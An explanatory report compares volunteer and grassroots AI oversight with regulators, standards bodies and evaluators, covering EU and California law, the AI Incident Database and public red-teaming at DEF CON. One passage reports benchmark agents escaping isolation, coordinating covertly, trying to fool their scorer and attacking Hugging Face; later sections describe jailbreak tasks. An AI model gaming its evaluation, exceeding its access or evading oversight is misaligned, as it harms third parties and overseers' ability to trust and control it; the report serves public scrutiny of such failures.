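# Volunteers and grassroots groups in AI safety, compared with regulators and standards bodies

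## Who oversees AI safety, and where volunteers come in

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm through error, misuse or behaviour their makers never intended. Overseeing it means finding out how the systems and the companies behind them behave, then getting somebody to act on the findings. Paid professionals do most of this work: civil servants, engineers on standards committees, safety staff inside AI companies and outside testers. Volunteers also do a good deal. They file reports of AI failures, try to break chatbots at hacker conferences, compare companies' conduct with their published promises, run support groups for people whom chatbots have harmed, and protest outside company offices. How much this unpaid work adds depends on what the professionals already cover and what they lack the power to do.

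### The professionals

A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand information, investigate or punish. Standards bodies run committees that write technical specifications, usually by consensus among the experts who attend, but they have none of a regulator's legal powers. AI companies employ safety teams to test their models and advise on releasing them. A third-party evaluator is a professional outside organisation that tests or inspects AI systems with permission from a developer or a government.

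| Overseer | Who pays | What it may see | What it can compel | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Taxpayers | Whatever the law lets it demand | Disclosure, changes to a product, fines | Government and the courts |
| Standards body | Member organisations and buyers of standards; employers cover most experts' time | What the experts at the table choose to share | Nothing directly | Its member organisations |
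| Company safety team | The company | Potentially everything, including unreleased models | Only what executives allow | Executives and the board |
| Third-party evaluator | Donors, governments or the companies themselves | What the developer or government agrees to show | Nothing | Its own board and its funders |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a full regulator. It supervises the makers of general-purpose models, the EU's term for systems such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. Through the Office, the Commission can demand a company's technical documents, test its models, order changes, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but enforcement started only a year later, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last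 updated in October 2026).

Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write much of the technical detail of European AI law. They draft harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Their committees cannot compel anyone, but they settle a large part of what the law demands in practice. They can also delay the law. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. As of October 2026, the European Parliament listed one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers companies to a code of practice, which brings no presumption of compliance.

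OpenAI's own reviewers and an outside evaluator, METR, both investigated an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each AI agent (a model acting on its own through software tools) must break into a target program and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the fullest outside account, describes how agents stuck on these tasks found that they could leave one another messages in the cache of a shared software repository, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents joined this message board. They soon worked out how to generate the flags, but assumed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had done it. They therefore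 looked for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly, it seems, for clues to how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check.

OpenAI investigated the break-in with its own staff and outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Its staff had access to this kind of model, which outsiders ordinarily cannot test. But internal reviewers lack authority over their own bosses. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The company also decides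 how much of an internal review to publish, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some matters remained undisclosed even after the reports came out.

METR is a non-profit research organisation that tests advanced AI models. Two of its employees and a third investigator, on contract from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, so they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover. The agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was out of scope, as were the company's plans for fixing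 things. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. METR's private report quoted over 100 raw passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. According to the cover, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where marked.

METR writes in a footnote that its investigators knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators stand by their conclusions, and METR deserves credit for disclosing this. But the footnote describes a pressure towards capture, which is the bending of an overseer's work towards the interests of those it oversees or those who fund it. The pressure arose without a fee because an evaluator without legal powers needs the company to grant access again next time.

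Three weeks later the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposed terms for such work. Under these terms, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, no payment should depend on the findings, and evaluators should keep full editorial control. METR's arrangement appears to meet the payment condition, but OpenAI's right to redact is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

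### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, puts duties on "high-risk" ones, requires transparency for others and leaves the rest unregulated. General-purpose models have separate rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, followed in December 2026.

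In May 2026 the EU's legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. Uses such as CV-sorting and credit scoring were due to come under the rules in August 2026 but now have until 2 December 2027, so people turned down by a CV-sorting program before then won't have the Act's main protections. AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots, has until 2 August 2028.

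California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that says how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As enacted, the law does not require an outside audit, but that may change. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

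The US government relies on AI companies to consent to oversight. A voluntary framework for federal review of advanced models accompanies an executive order of 2 June 2026, but the administration kept the framework confidential. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter asking the president to release it. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name comes from an executive order of the same day that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The one-page accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, as Basu reports.

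The companies' pledges gained dates on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The controls directly address the kind of failure that hit Hugging Face. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes their purpose as ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But the pledges remain voluntary, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of the five dated commitments requires a company to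 publish its auditor's findings.

The accord's auditors will also work for the companies they audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and stands to gain from tighter rules about who may do them, but the question is still fair. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit with no assessments to sell, similarly warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly built system of outside assessment could miss the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which is a problem for even a scrupulous auditor.

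### Who counts as a volunteer

These arrangements do very little to involve the public, so people who want a part in overseeing AI mostly have to act without being invited. Official guidance on responsible AI often says that companies should consult the people their systems affect. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 such documents with AI practitioners' accounts of their own work, gathered from 130 survey responses and ten interviews. The documents recommend consultation as a way to share decision-making power, anticipate risks and allow public scrutiny. In practice, commercial priorities drove it, chiefly value to customers and compliance with rules. Three-quarters of the survey respondents came from a commercial pool of research participants, so the sample doesn't represent the whole industry, but earlier research with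 practitioners also found that public participation was rare.

Many of the people who take part are called volunteers, but the term fits only some of them. A volunteer does oversight work that nobody pays them for, such as a programmer who logs chatbot failures in the evenings or a protester who takes a day's leave to attend. Volunteers choose what to look at and can stop when they like. Their free time and savings limit what they can do.

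An engineer whom an AI company sends to a standards committee may cost the committee nothing, and in that sense volunteers. But the company still pays the engineer's salary and travel expenses, and in return it gets a say in the text of the standard. A consumer advocate who attends on days off may have the same formal standing but be unable to come to every meeting.

Small non-profits with one to three staff sit somewhere in between. Donations usually pay the salaries, and unpaid supporters may do much of the remaining work. Some are grassroots groups, which draw their work and standing mainly from members of the public. Others are watchdogs, outside groups without legal power that check whether companies keep their promises and obey the law. The Midas Project, for example, tracks AI companies' safety commitments. Organisations this small can act within days, but a single resignation or lost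 grant can force one to close.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is a professional civil society organisation, meaning a non-profit that is independent of government and business and speaks for a public interest. It has a board, and its staff cover subjects from AI to elections. When CDT answers a government consultation, paid staff represent that public interest. Counting such organisations as volunteers makes unpaid effort look far better resourced than it is.

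### Pay, expertise and authority

Pay, expertise and legal authority are separate things, and they don't form a single scale from amateur to official. Pay affects how long people can keep working and whom they might hesitate to offend. Expertise affects whether their findings are right, but only legal authority obliges anyone to respond to those findings.

The Hugging Face investigation shows that pay, skill, access and authority don't always go together. METR's investigators were professionals who charged OpenAI nothing, and they had no power to demand transcripts. OpenAI's safety staff had salaries, skill and far better access, but if the New York Times report is right, their executives could still ignore them. A regulator can have a legal right to a company's documents but too few specialists to make sense of them. A parent who has watched a chatbot feed a child's delusion may have no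 technical training and no standing with any of these bodies, but knows what happened at home, which no laboratory test would have recorded. Some volunteers are security researchers who are as skilled as the professionals and do this work at the weekend.

Whether oversight was unpaid is a poor guide to its quality or effect. Three other questions are more useful. The first is what the volunteers supplied, which might be evidence, labour, public pressure or care for people in trouble, and whether a professional was already supplying the same thing. The second is what the formal body did with it. A regulator might open an investigation, while a company might thank its testers and change nothing, and a volunteer group can work for years without learning which kind of response it got. The third is what people gave up to do the work. Unpaid work uses up evenings and savings, and sometimes damages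 health, and the organisation that benefits may never notice. Maintainers of open-source software, code that anyone may use and change, have made similar sacrifices for decades.

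## The AI Incident Database and official incident reporting

The AI Incident Database is a free public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone, or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report or download the whole collection. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started it as a spreadsheet in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that aviation and nuclear power had long kept systematic records of their failures, while AI companies had no shared record of theirs and kept repeating one another's mistakes. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, helped build the database, which opened to the public in November 2020. A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*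 (McGregor, 2026), a talk at the US standards agency NIST.

### Who submits and who edits

*Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) profiles the database's four editors in 2023. Daniel Atherton and Kate Perkins were volunteers, while Khoa Lam and Janet Schwartz were staff. Perkins read a magazine article about the project in 2021, started sending in reports and became an editor the next year. Half of the active editors had earned their positions this way, by submitting many good incident reports.

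The team has since shrunk. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *About* page listed two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor, and McGregor's NIST slides list only Atherton as the editing team. Atherton has a PhD in English and teaches at Georgetown University. By July he had submitted 3,336 reports, roughly half the collection. Anonymous contributors had submitted 934, and Lam had submitted 417.

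It is harder to tell who is paid today. The About page calls Atherton the lead editor and mentions "volunteer contributors" among the people he works with, which suggests that he is no longer a volunteer but doesn't prove it. Tax records don't settle the question either. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a summary of the non-profit's 2023 filing, shows no revenue, no employees and unpaid officers, although two editors were on the staff that year. The likely reason is that another charity handles the money. Granted AI, a grants directory, notes that the Collaborative reports all its expenses through the Players Philanthropy Fund. Cause IQ also lists a $550,000 grant to the Collaborative from the Waking Up Foundation, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $100,000.

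The AI Incident Database announced in *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024) that the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, had taken over development of its code in February 2024. The four institute engineers listed on the database's About page are employer-paid experts. "Volunteer" therefore describes many of the people who submit reports better than it describes the core team, though some regular submitters work on AI risk at universities or law firms and may submit reports during paid time.

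### From a news story to a record

On 14 July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint at her home in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud. Facial recognition software had matched her to a woman on surveillance video, and a detective had then compared the footage with her driving licence photo and social media accounts. According to InForum's *AI error jails innocent grandmother for months in Fargo fraud case* (2026), Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail before officers flew her to North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. Fargo police first interviewed her on 19 December, when her lawyer already had bank records placing her 1,200 miles away at the time of the fraud. She left jail on Christmas Eve in summer clothes, with no way home.

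This is incident 1416 in the database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which reached its second version in October, gives the rules for handling such a case. An editor first enters the news story as a report, keeping its wording intact because a report is evidence. The separate incident record is a short summary of the event in the editors' own words, with all the relevant reports attached.

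The database records an event only if it is specific and at least one adequate source shows that an identifiable AI system helped to cause harm or near harm. To judge causation, the editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Lipps lived in another part of the country and came to the detective's attention through the match, so the answer is almost certainly no. The detective's judgement by eye, and the failure to telephone her before sending marshals, may well have done more damage than the software. But Atherton and McGregor don't require the AI to be the sole or main cause, and they count human operators and office routines as parts of the system.

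Lipps suffered actual harm. If a judge had seen her bank records and refused the warrant, editors could probably have filed the episode as near harm. In a near harm, something outside the system stops events that could easily have caused harm, such as when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down normally doesn't qualify, because built-in safeguards usually don't count. The editors also leave out most benchmark failures, service outages and chatbot errors that nobody relied on.

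Before creating a record, an editor searches for an existing one. Further coverage of the same event, or a later lawsuit or official inquiry, becomes another report on the old record. The Lipps record had four reports in an early copy and eight by November 2026. MPR News (2026) reported that Fargo's police chief promised investigators training in how to read facial recognition results. Such a promise is what the guide calls an incident response, and it belongs on the same record.

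Other people's wrongful arrests are separate events. The ACLU of Georgia lists more than a dozen that followed facial recognition searches, including those of Trevis Williams in New York in April 2025 and Beau Burgess in Orlando that August. The database's editors can file a similar event as a "variant" of a known incident only if the same system caused similar harm in a similar way. If they don't know which software the police used, the guide points them to a looser "related incident" link.

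The record uses the date of the arrest. Editors prefer the date of the harmful event to that of a lawsuit or news story, so that people can search for incidents by when the harm occurred.

The editors are most careful about wording, because they don't judge whether the claims they file are true. The title on the AI Incident Database's *Angela Lipps* page begins "Purported Facial Recognition Error Reportedly Led to Arrest and Monthslong Jailing". In their guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to state admitted events directly and hedge only what remains in dispute. The page's summary is more cautious than that, saying Lipps "was reportedly jailed" even though nobody disputes that she was.

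A more serious problem is that the tags list the Fargo Police Department as the user of the software but omit the neighbouring West Fargo police, who made the match, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Anyone who searches for West Fargo's police by tag will miss the case. The tags also omit Clearview AI, the facial recognition company that West Fargo uses. That omission is defensible, because the guide forbids editors to guess a developer from circumstantial evidence. Omitting West Fargo's police is harder to defend, because their chief publicly confirmed the match.

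### Cases that resist filing

The Lipps case is an easy one, with a single victim and a clear date. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and described the ones that were hard to handle with their method.

One difficulty was dating incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse thousands of families of fraud. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because some of the families' children went into foster care. Deciding what counts as one incident is just as hard. A single record for the whole scandal hides the individual families, but a record for each family would swamp the database and obscure the common cause. Popular chatbots make this decision harder, because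 even a rare error can affect thousands of people in almost the same way.

Some harms show up only in aggregate. Incident 348 concerns reports that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It's hard to identify any one viewer whom this injured, but if it polarised the public, it arguably harmed society. The database's editors record such cases but admit that they are the hardest to compare with others.

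Paeth and colleagues separate facts that outsiders lack from facts that nobody can recover. A company may know which version of a model was running when the public doesn't. But logs may never have existed, and the but-for test requires judging what would have happened in different circumstances, so even a company with complete records could be unsure of the answer. A legal duty to report to an official scheme can therefore reveal only the facts that outsiders lack. A classification system that some of the team built for the database partly addresses the remaining uncertainty by having annotators mark each technical cause as known or potential.

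### Three official systems

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a public incident monitor that uses software for the work Atherton does by hand. It starts from a commercial news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models from OpenAI sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and everything else. They then classify each article separately, use the majority result to override the first label, write the summary and merge similar events, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. That page gives the number of incidents and hazards found each day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The OECD does not independently verify any of this information.

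California and the EU instead require companies to report to the authorities. Under California's SB 53, companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU AI Act sets separate reporting duties for providers of high-risk systems and for makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

| System | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What the public sees |
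|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone who chooses to | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played an important part | None | Every record, with its reports |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software gathers news | Actual harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | None; the software checks events one to four days old | Machine-written summaries, with news articles |
| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after loss of control or theft of a model; dangerous deception of the developer by its own model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
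| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | No public register |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Makers of the models | Serious incidents, defined as above | Without undue delay | No public register |

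The OECD's monitor recorded the Lipps case in a May entry, *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026), but combined it with the case of a Baltimore student whom a surveillance system had wrongly flagged as carrying a gun. The two events involved different technology in different states, and the editors of the AI Incident Database would have kept them separate. A news article that mentioned both cases could easily have led the OECD's software to treat them as one. The OECD also acknowledges that the software is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event, which is a problem for wrongful arrests because stories about them tend to develop over months.

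SB 53 would not have covered the case even if it had happened in California. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also applies only to developers who train models with enormous computing power, which a police facial recognition tool doesn't need. Members of the public can also use the state's reporting channel, but only to report the same kinds of event.

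European law comes closer to covering this case. Police use of facial recognition on recorded footage falls in the Act's high-risk category, and a wrongful arrest could qualify as a serious incident if it breached fundamental-rights law. But the high-risk rules apply only from December 2027, and the case happened in North Dakota. Even if a similar arrest happened in Europe after that date, the main duty to report would lie with the software company, which might hear about the arrest only if the police passed it on. The Act also requires users of a system to inform the provider and the authorities, but police may withhold sensitive operational data, and the public would probably still learn of the arrest from a newspaper.

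Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, notes that only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet the European and Californian thresholds. Volunteers are left to record most ordinary harm, including jailings, scams and bad court filings. Official channels can reach events that volunteers have no way of seeing. If a model dangerously deceives its developer's staff, there may be no victim to talk to a reporter and no court file to request. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents became public because the agents broke into another company. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might have learned of the incident only through a mandatory report.

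The professional systems also draw on the database. According to McGregor, the project helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. MIT researchers use a language model to sort the database's reports by type of risk and severity. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* credits the Responsible AI Collaborative with reviewing the submissions and ensuring their quality, so this widely cited automated tracker still depends in part on one English teacher's reading of the reports.

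### Dependence on the press

Lipps spent months in jail and was released before the story that put her in the database appeared, so editors had nothing to file while she was held. The story appeared because WDAY, a local television station, obtained the police file through an open records request. Without that request, the database would probably not include her case, incident 1416.

Atherton acknowledged to Booth that news coverage captures only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI harms, and that not all of the coverage reaches the database. According to the guide, wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language stories are likely to be overrepresented. Harm inside private organisations, or in the routine work of a benefits office, may never become public. Some groups collect testimony directly from people harmed by chatbots, and can find cases that no journalist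 covered.

Trends in the number of reported incidents can therefore mislead. Reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth, and the total for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed that for all of 2024. Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer press attention. The count also isn't adjusted for how much AI is used. Crashes of self-driving cars, for example, can increase while each mile gets safer, because there are more of the cars. The database is unsuitable for ranking companies by safety, and its editors tell researchers not to use it that way.

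The editors also have no power to investigate. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts this with airliner crashes in the United States, where specialist teams from the National Transportation Safety Board examine the crash and publish detailed findings. Atherton can't require West Fargo's police to say how strong the match was, what other faces the software returned or who decided that one resemblance was enough. Another police force would need these facts to avoid repeating the mistake. Basic details are often missing too. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 have no known developer, often because coverage of a scam names the platform where it spread but not the tool that made it.

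Companies have much of this information and good reason to keep it private. McGregor explains that plaintiffs' lawyers look for written accounts of what a product did wrong. McGregor therefore advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This might well make products safer, but the public would not see the incident reports. The advice is surprising from the founder of a public database, and it shows how far the original hope that companies would share their failures has faded.

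McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because officials and companies are already used to cooperating on them. That is probably realistic, but a government that followed the advice would miss Lipps's case, because nobody attacked the software that picked her out. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would create a path to federal incident reporting and covers safety failures and misuse as well as security.

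The database is also constrained by labour. Matching a new report to the right incident takes an expert's time, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) identifies this manual step as a limit on the database's growth. The editors have had software that suggests likely duplicates since 2022, but a person still decides. The roundups of new incidents on the AI Incident Database's *Blog* may show a small sign of strain. Atherton has written all of them since March 2024, and they have slowed from monthly to every two months and, since late 2025, to every three. The slowdown could have an innocent explanation, but the pattern is familiar in open-source projects, and a project that depends this heavily on one person would be in trouble if he stopped.

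### Sponsors from the compliance industry

The database had over 400,000 active users in 2025, and serving them has become expensive. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) reports that traffic exceeded the servers' free capacity in December 2025. The previous month, users (or possibly AI agents) had downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 copies of the complete database.

To pay for this, the project has turned to firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services, which help other companies manage AI risks and follow the rules. McGregor reasons that foundations like to fund new projects and are poorly suited to paying for maintenance year after year, whereas compliance firms have a lasting commercial use for the data. These firms already profit from it; a Google search for the database's address brings up a first page full of their advertisements. A one-year trial began in January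 2026 with Trustible, a maker of AI governance software, as the lead sponsor.

An AI developer such as OpenAI would gain if embarrassing incidents disappeared, but Trustible sells protection against incidents, so it gains when there are many of them and they look alarming. Incidents also help it sell that protection. In the announcement by Trustible (2026), McGregor says that the company can link its recommendations to the harms its customers want to prevent, and that this answers the question "why spend money on AI governance?" The more likely bias is therefore towards a low threshold for what counts as an incident, or towards the kinds of failure that Trustible's software addresses. A subtler risk is bias in the other direction, because Trustible's customers use AI themselves and one of them could appear in the database as the company that caused the harm.

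Trustible has promised not to help decide which incidents the database logs or how editors evaluate them. That is a good promise, but it fits poorly with McGregor's list of sponsor benefits, which includes "direct input into the development of the database" and early access to incident data. Input into development may mean only requests for software features, but the choice of categories and search tools still affects what people find. Early access also lets paying firms see information before others, although volunteers helped to collect it for everyone.

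*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) appeared on the database's blog in August 2026. It describes Trustible's method for matching past incidents to a company's current uses of AI. Kornilova was a Trustible director, and McGregor and Atherton were the database's two editors. According to a note beneath the post, Trustible did not pay for it and the blog accepts no paid articles. The post also states the method's limits openly, but it still gives a sponsor favourable publicity under both editors' names.

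None of this shows that a sponsor has changed a record, and the project has better defences than most. Its rules and data are public, so an outsider can check whether an entry matches its sources. A missing entry is much harder to notice, and submitters are best placed to do so because they know what they sent in. The project could help them by publishing its reasons for rejecting submissions that involve a sponsor or a sponsor's customers. The trial year ends in January 2027, when the editors will have to ask the same firms for more money.

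## Public testing of AI models at DEF CON and after

The editors of the AI Incident Database can log a failure only after it has happened. Red teamers look for failures in advance by deliberately trying to make a system fail, so that its developers can fix it. AI companies mostly do this in private, with their own staff or contractors. In August 2023, eight of them let the public test their models at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas.

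### Fifty minutes each

The idea grew out of a workshop in Austin that March, where community college students tried to hack an AI model. Sven Cattell, founder of DEF CON's AI Village, and Austin Carson, president of the non-profit SeedAI, helped lead it. US government officials took an interest, according to Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023). AI Village and SeedAI then organised the DEF CON event with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethical AI team. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public assessment of its kind. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More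 Than 165,000 Messages*.

About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened. Each contestant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a US law or state a stereotype as fact. Contestants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and seven judges scored them, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Only the top three scorers won prizes, each a graphics card worth $4,500. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states.

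The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 people, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702. The slides also give an acceptance rate of 45.39% and 3.82 conversations per user, but the totals work out to 42.3% and 7.8. The slides label the data as initial and don't explain either discrepancy.

Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) correctly reports that 15.5% of all conversations were successful. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* (2024) confusingly calls the 2,702 accepted submissions just "submissions", which leaves out the 3,682 that the judges rejected.

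These percentages don't measure how often a chatbot goes wrong in ordinary use, because contestants were trying to cause failures, picked their own tasks and submitted only what they thought had worked. The differences between tasks are still informative. Judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths and 61% for invented places, but only 20% for excusing human rights violations. The judges must also have worked quickly, since there were 6,384 submissions, or about 900 for each judge.

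The organisers published their report in April 2024, eight months after the event. They found that chatbots were fairly hard to push into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into factual errors. Chatbots often accepted a false claim in a question and built on it. One contestant falsely called Qatar the world's biggest iron producer in a question, and the chatbot described the country's large reserves of ore. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs.

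Readers of the report couldn't tell which company's model did worst. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' explanation that the data did not identify the vendors and that the systems were not comparable. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied products with extra layers of protection. The report's authors included people from Google and Cohere, and the participating companies saw it before publication. The authors describe their analysis as independent, and it may well have been, but companies risked little by taking part in a test that would not link their names to any failure.

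### Paying for flaws in OLMo

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls the next year's event at DEF CON, held in August 2024, "less flashy and more procedural". The 495 participants tested one named model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes far more about its models than most developers do. Participants wrote flaw reports, and the organisers had $10,000 to pay for good ones.

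The event's rules defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. Participants had to provide evidence of the flaw and show that it mattered and contradicted the model's documentation. One bad answer was rarely enough, because every language model gives some. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) explain that this definition covers unintended harms, such as a lawyer filing a brief full of court cases that a chatbot made up. This is one of their two examples, both from McGregor's own AI Incident Database.

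A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports, so the developer was ruling on complaints about its own model. Volunteers made this fairer by taking the participants' side and helping them improve rejected reports. The software also made it fairer by logging every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

The hackers were used to proving a point with a single successful attack, but the panel kept rejecting those. During the first day it introduced a $50 award for interesting single failures, alongside $500 for systematic ones. Participants then mass-produced the most common kind of attack, and by the evening the panel had stopped paying $50 for it. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single failures. He benefited from the $50 awards, then was frustrated again when they stopped covering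 his kind of attack. He persisted and eventually earned $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 that the panel paid for 200 reports. The total payout averaged about $15 for each of the 495 participants.

A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the panel rewrote the documentation to rule out that use. This was a real but modest result, because the organisers had deliberately written claims that no model could meet, and an Allen Institute document that participants never saw already ruled out legal advice. The model stayed the same, although McGregor and colleagues expect later versions to benefit from the reports. Perhaps the most useful discovery, which the panel made while processing reports, was that the event's set-up connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than expected.

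Reading the reports took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare reading each one to doing a small peer review, and the panel sent most back at the first stage. Unpaid maintainers of open-source software face the same problem with security reports, usually without a panel to share the work.

### Government partners

Humane Intelligence took public testing to governments. In autumn 2024 it ran an online exercise with NIST, the US standards agency, that any adult living in the United States could join. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own account, reports that 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make AI applications reveal television plots, suggest meals that broke a user's dietary rules, or give false travel directions. The tasks sound trivial by design. NIST (2025) explains that a plot spoiler stood in for private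 or dangerous information, so the public could test a safeguard without handling anything harmful.

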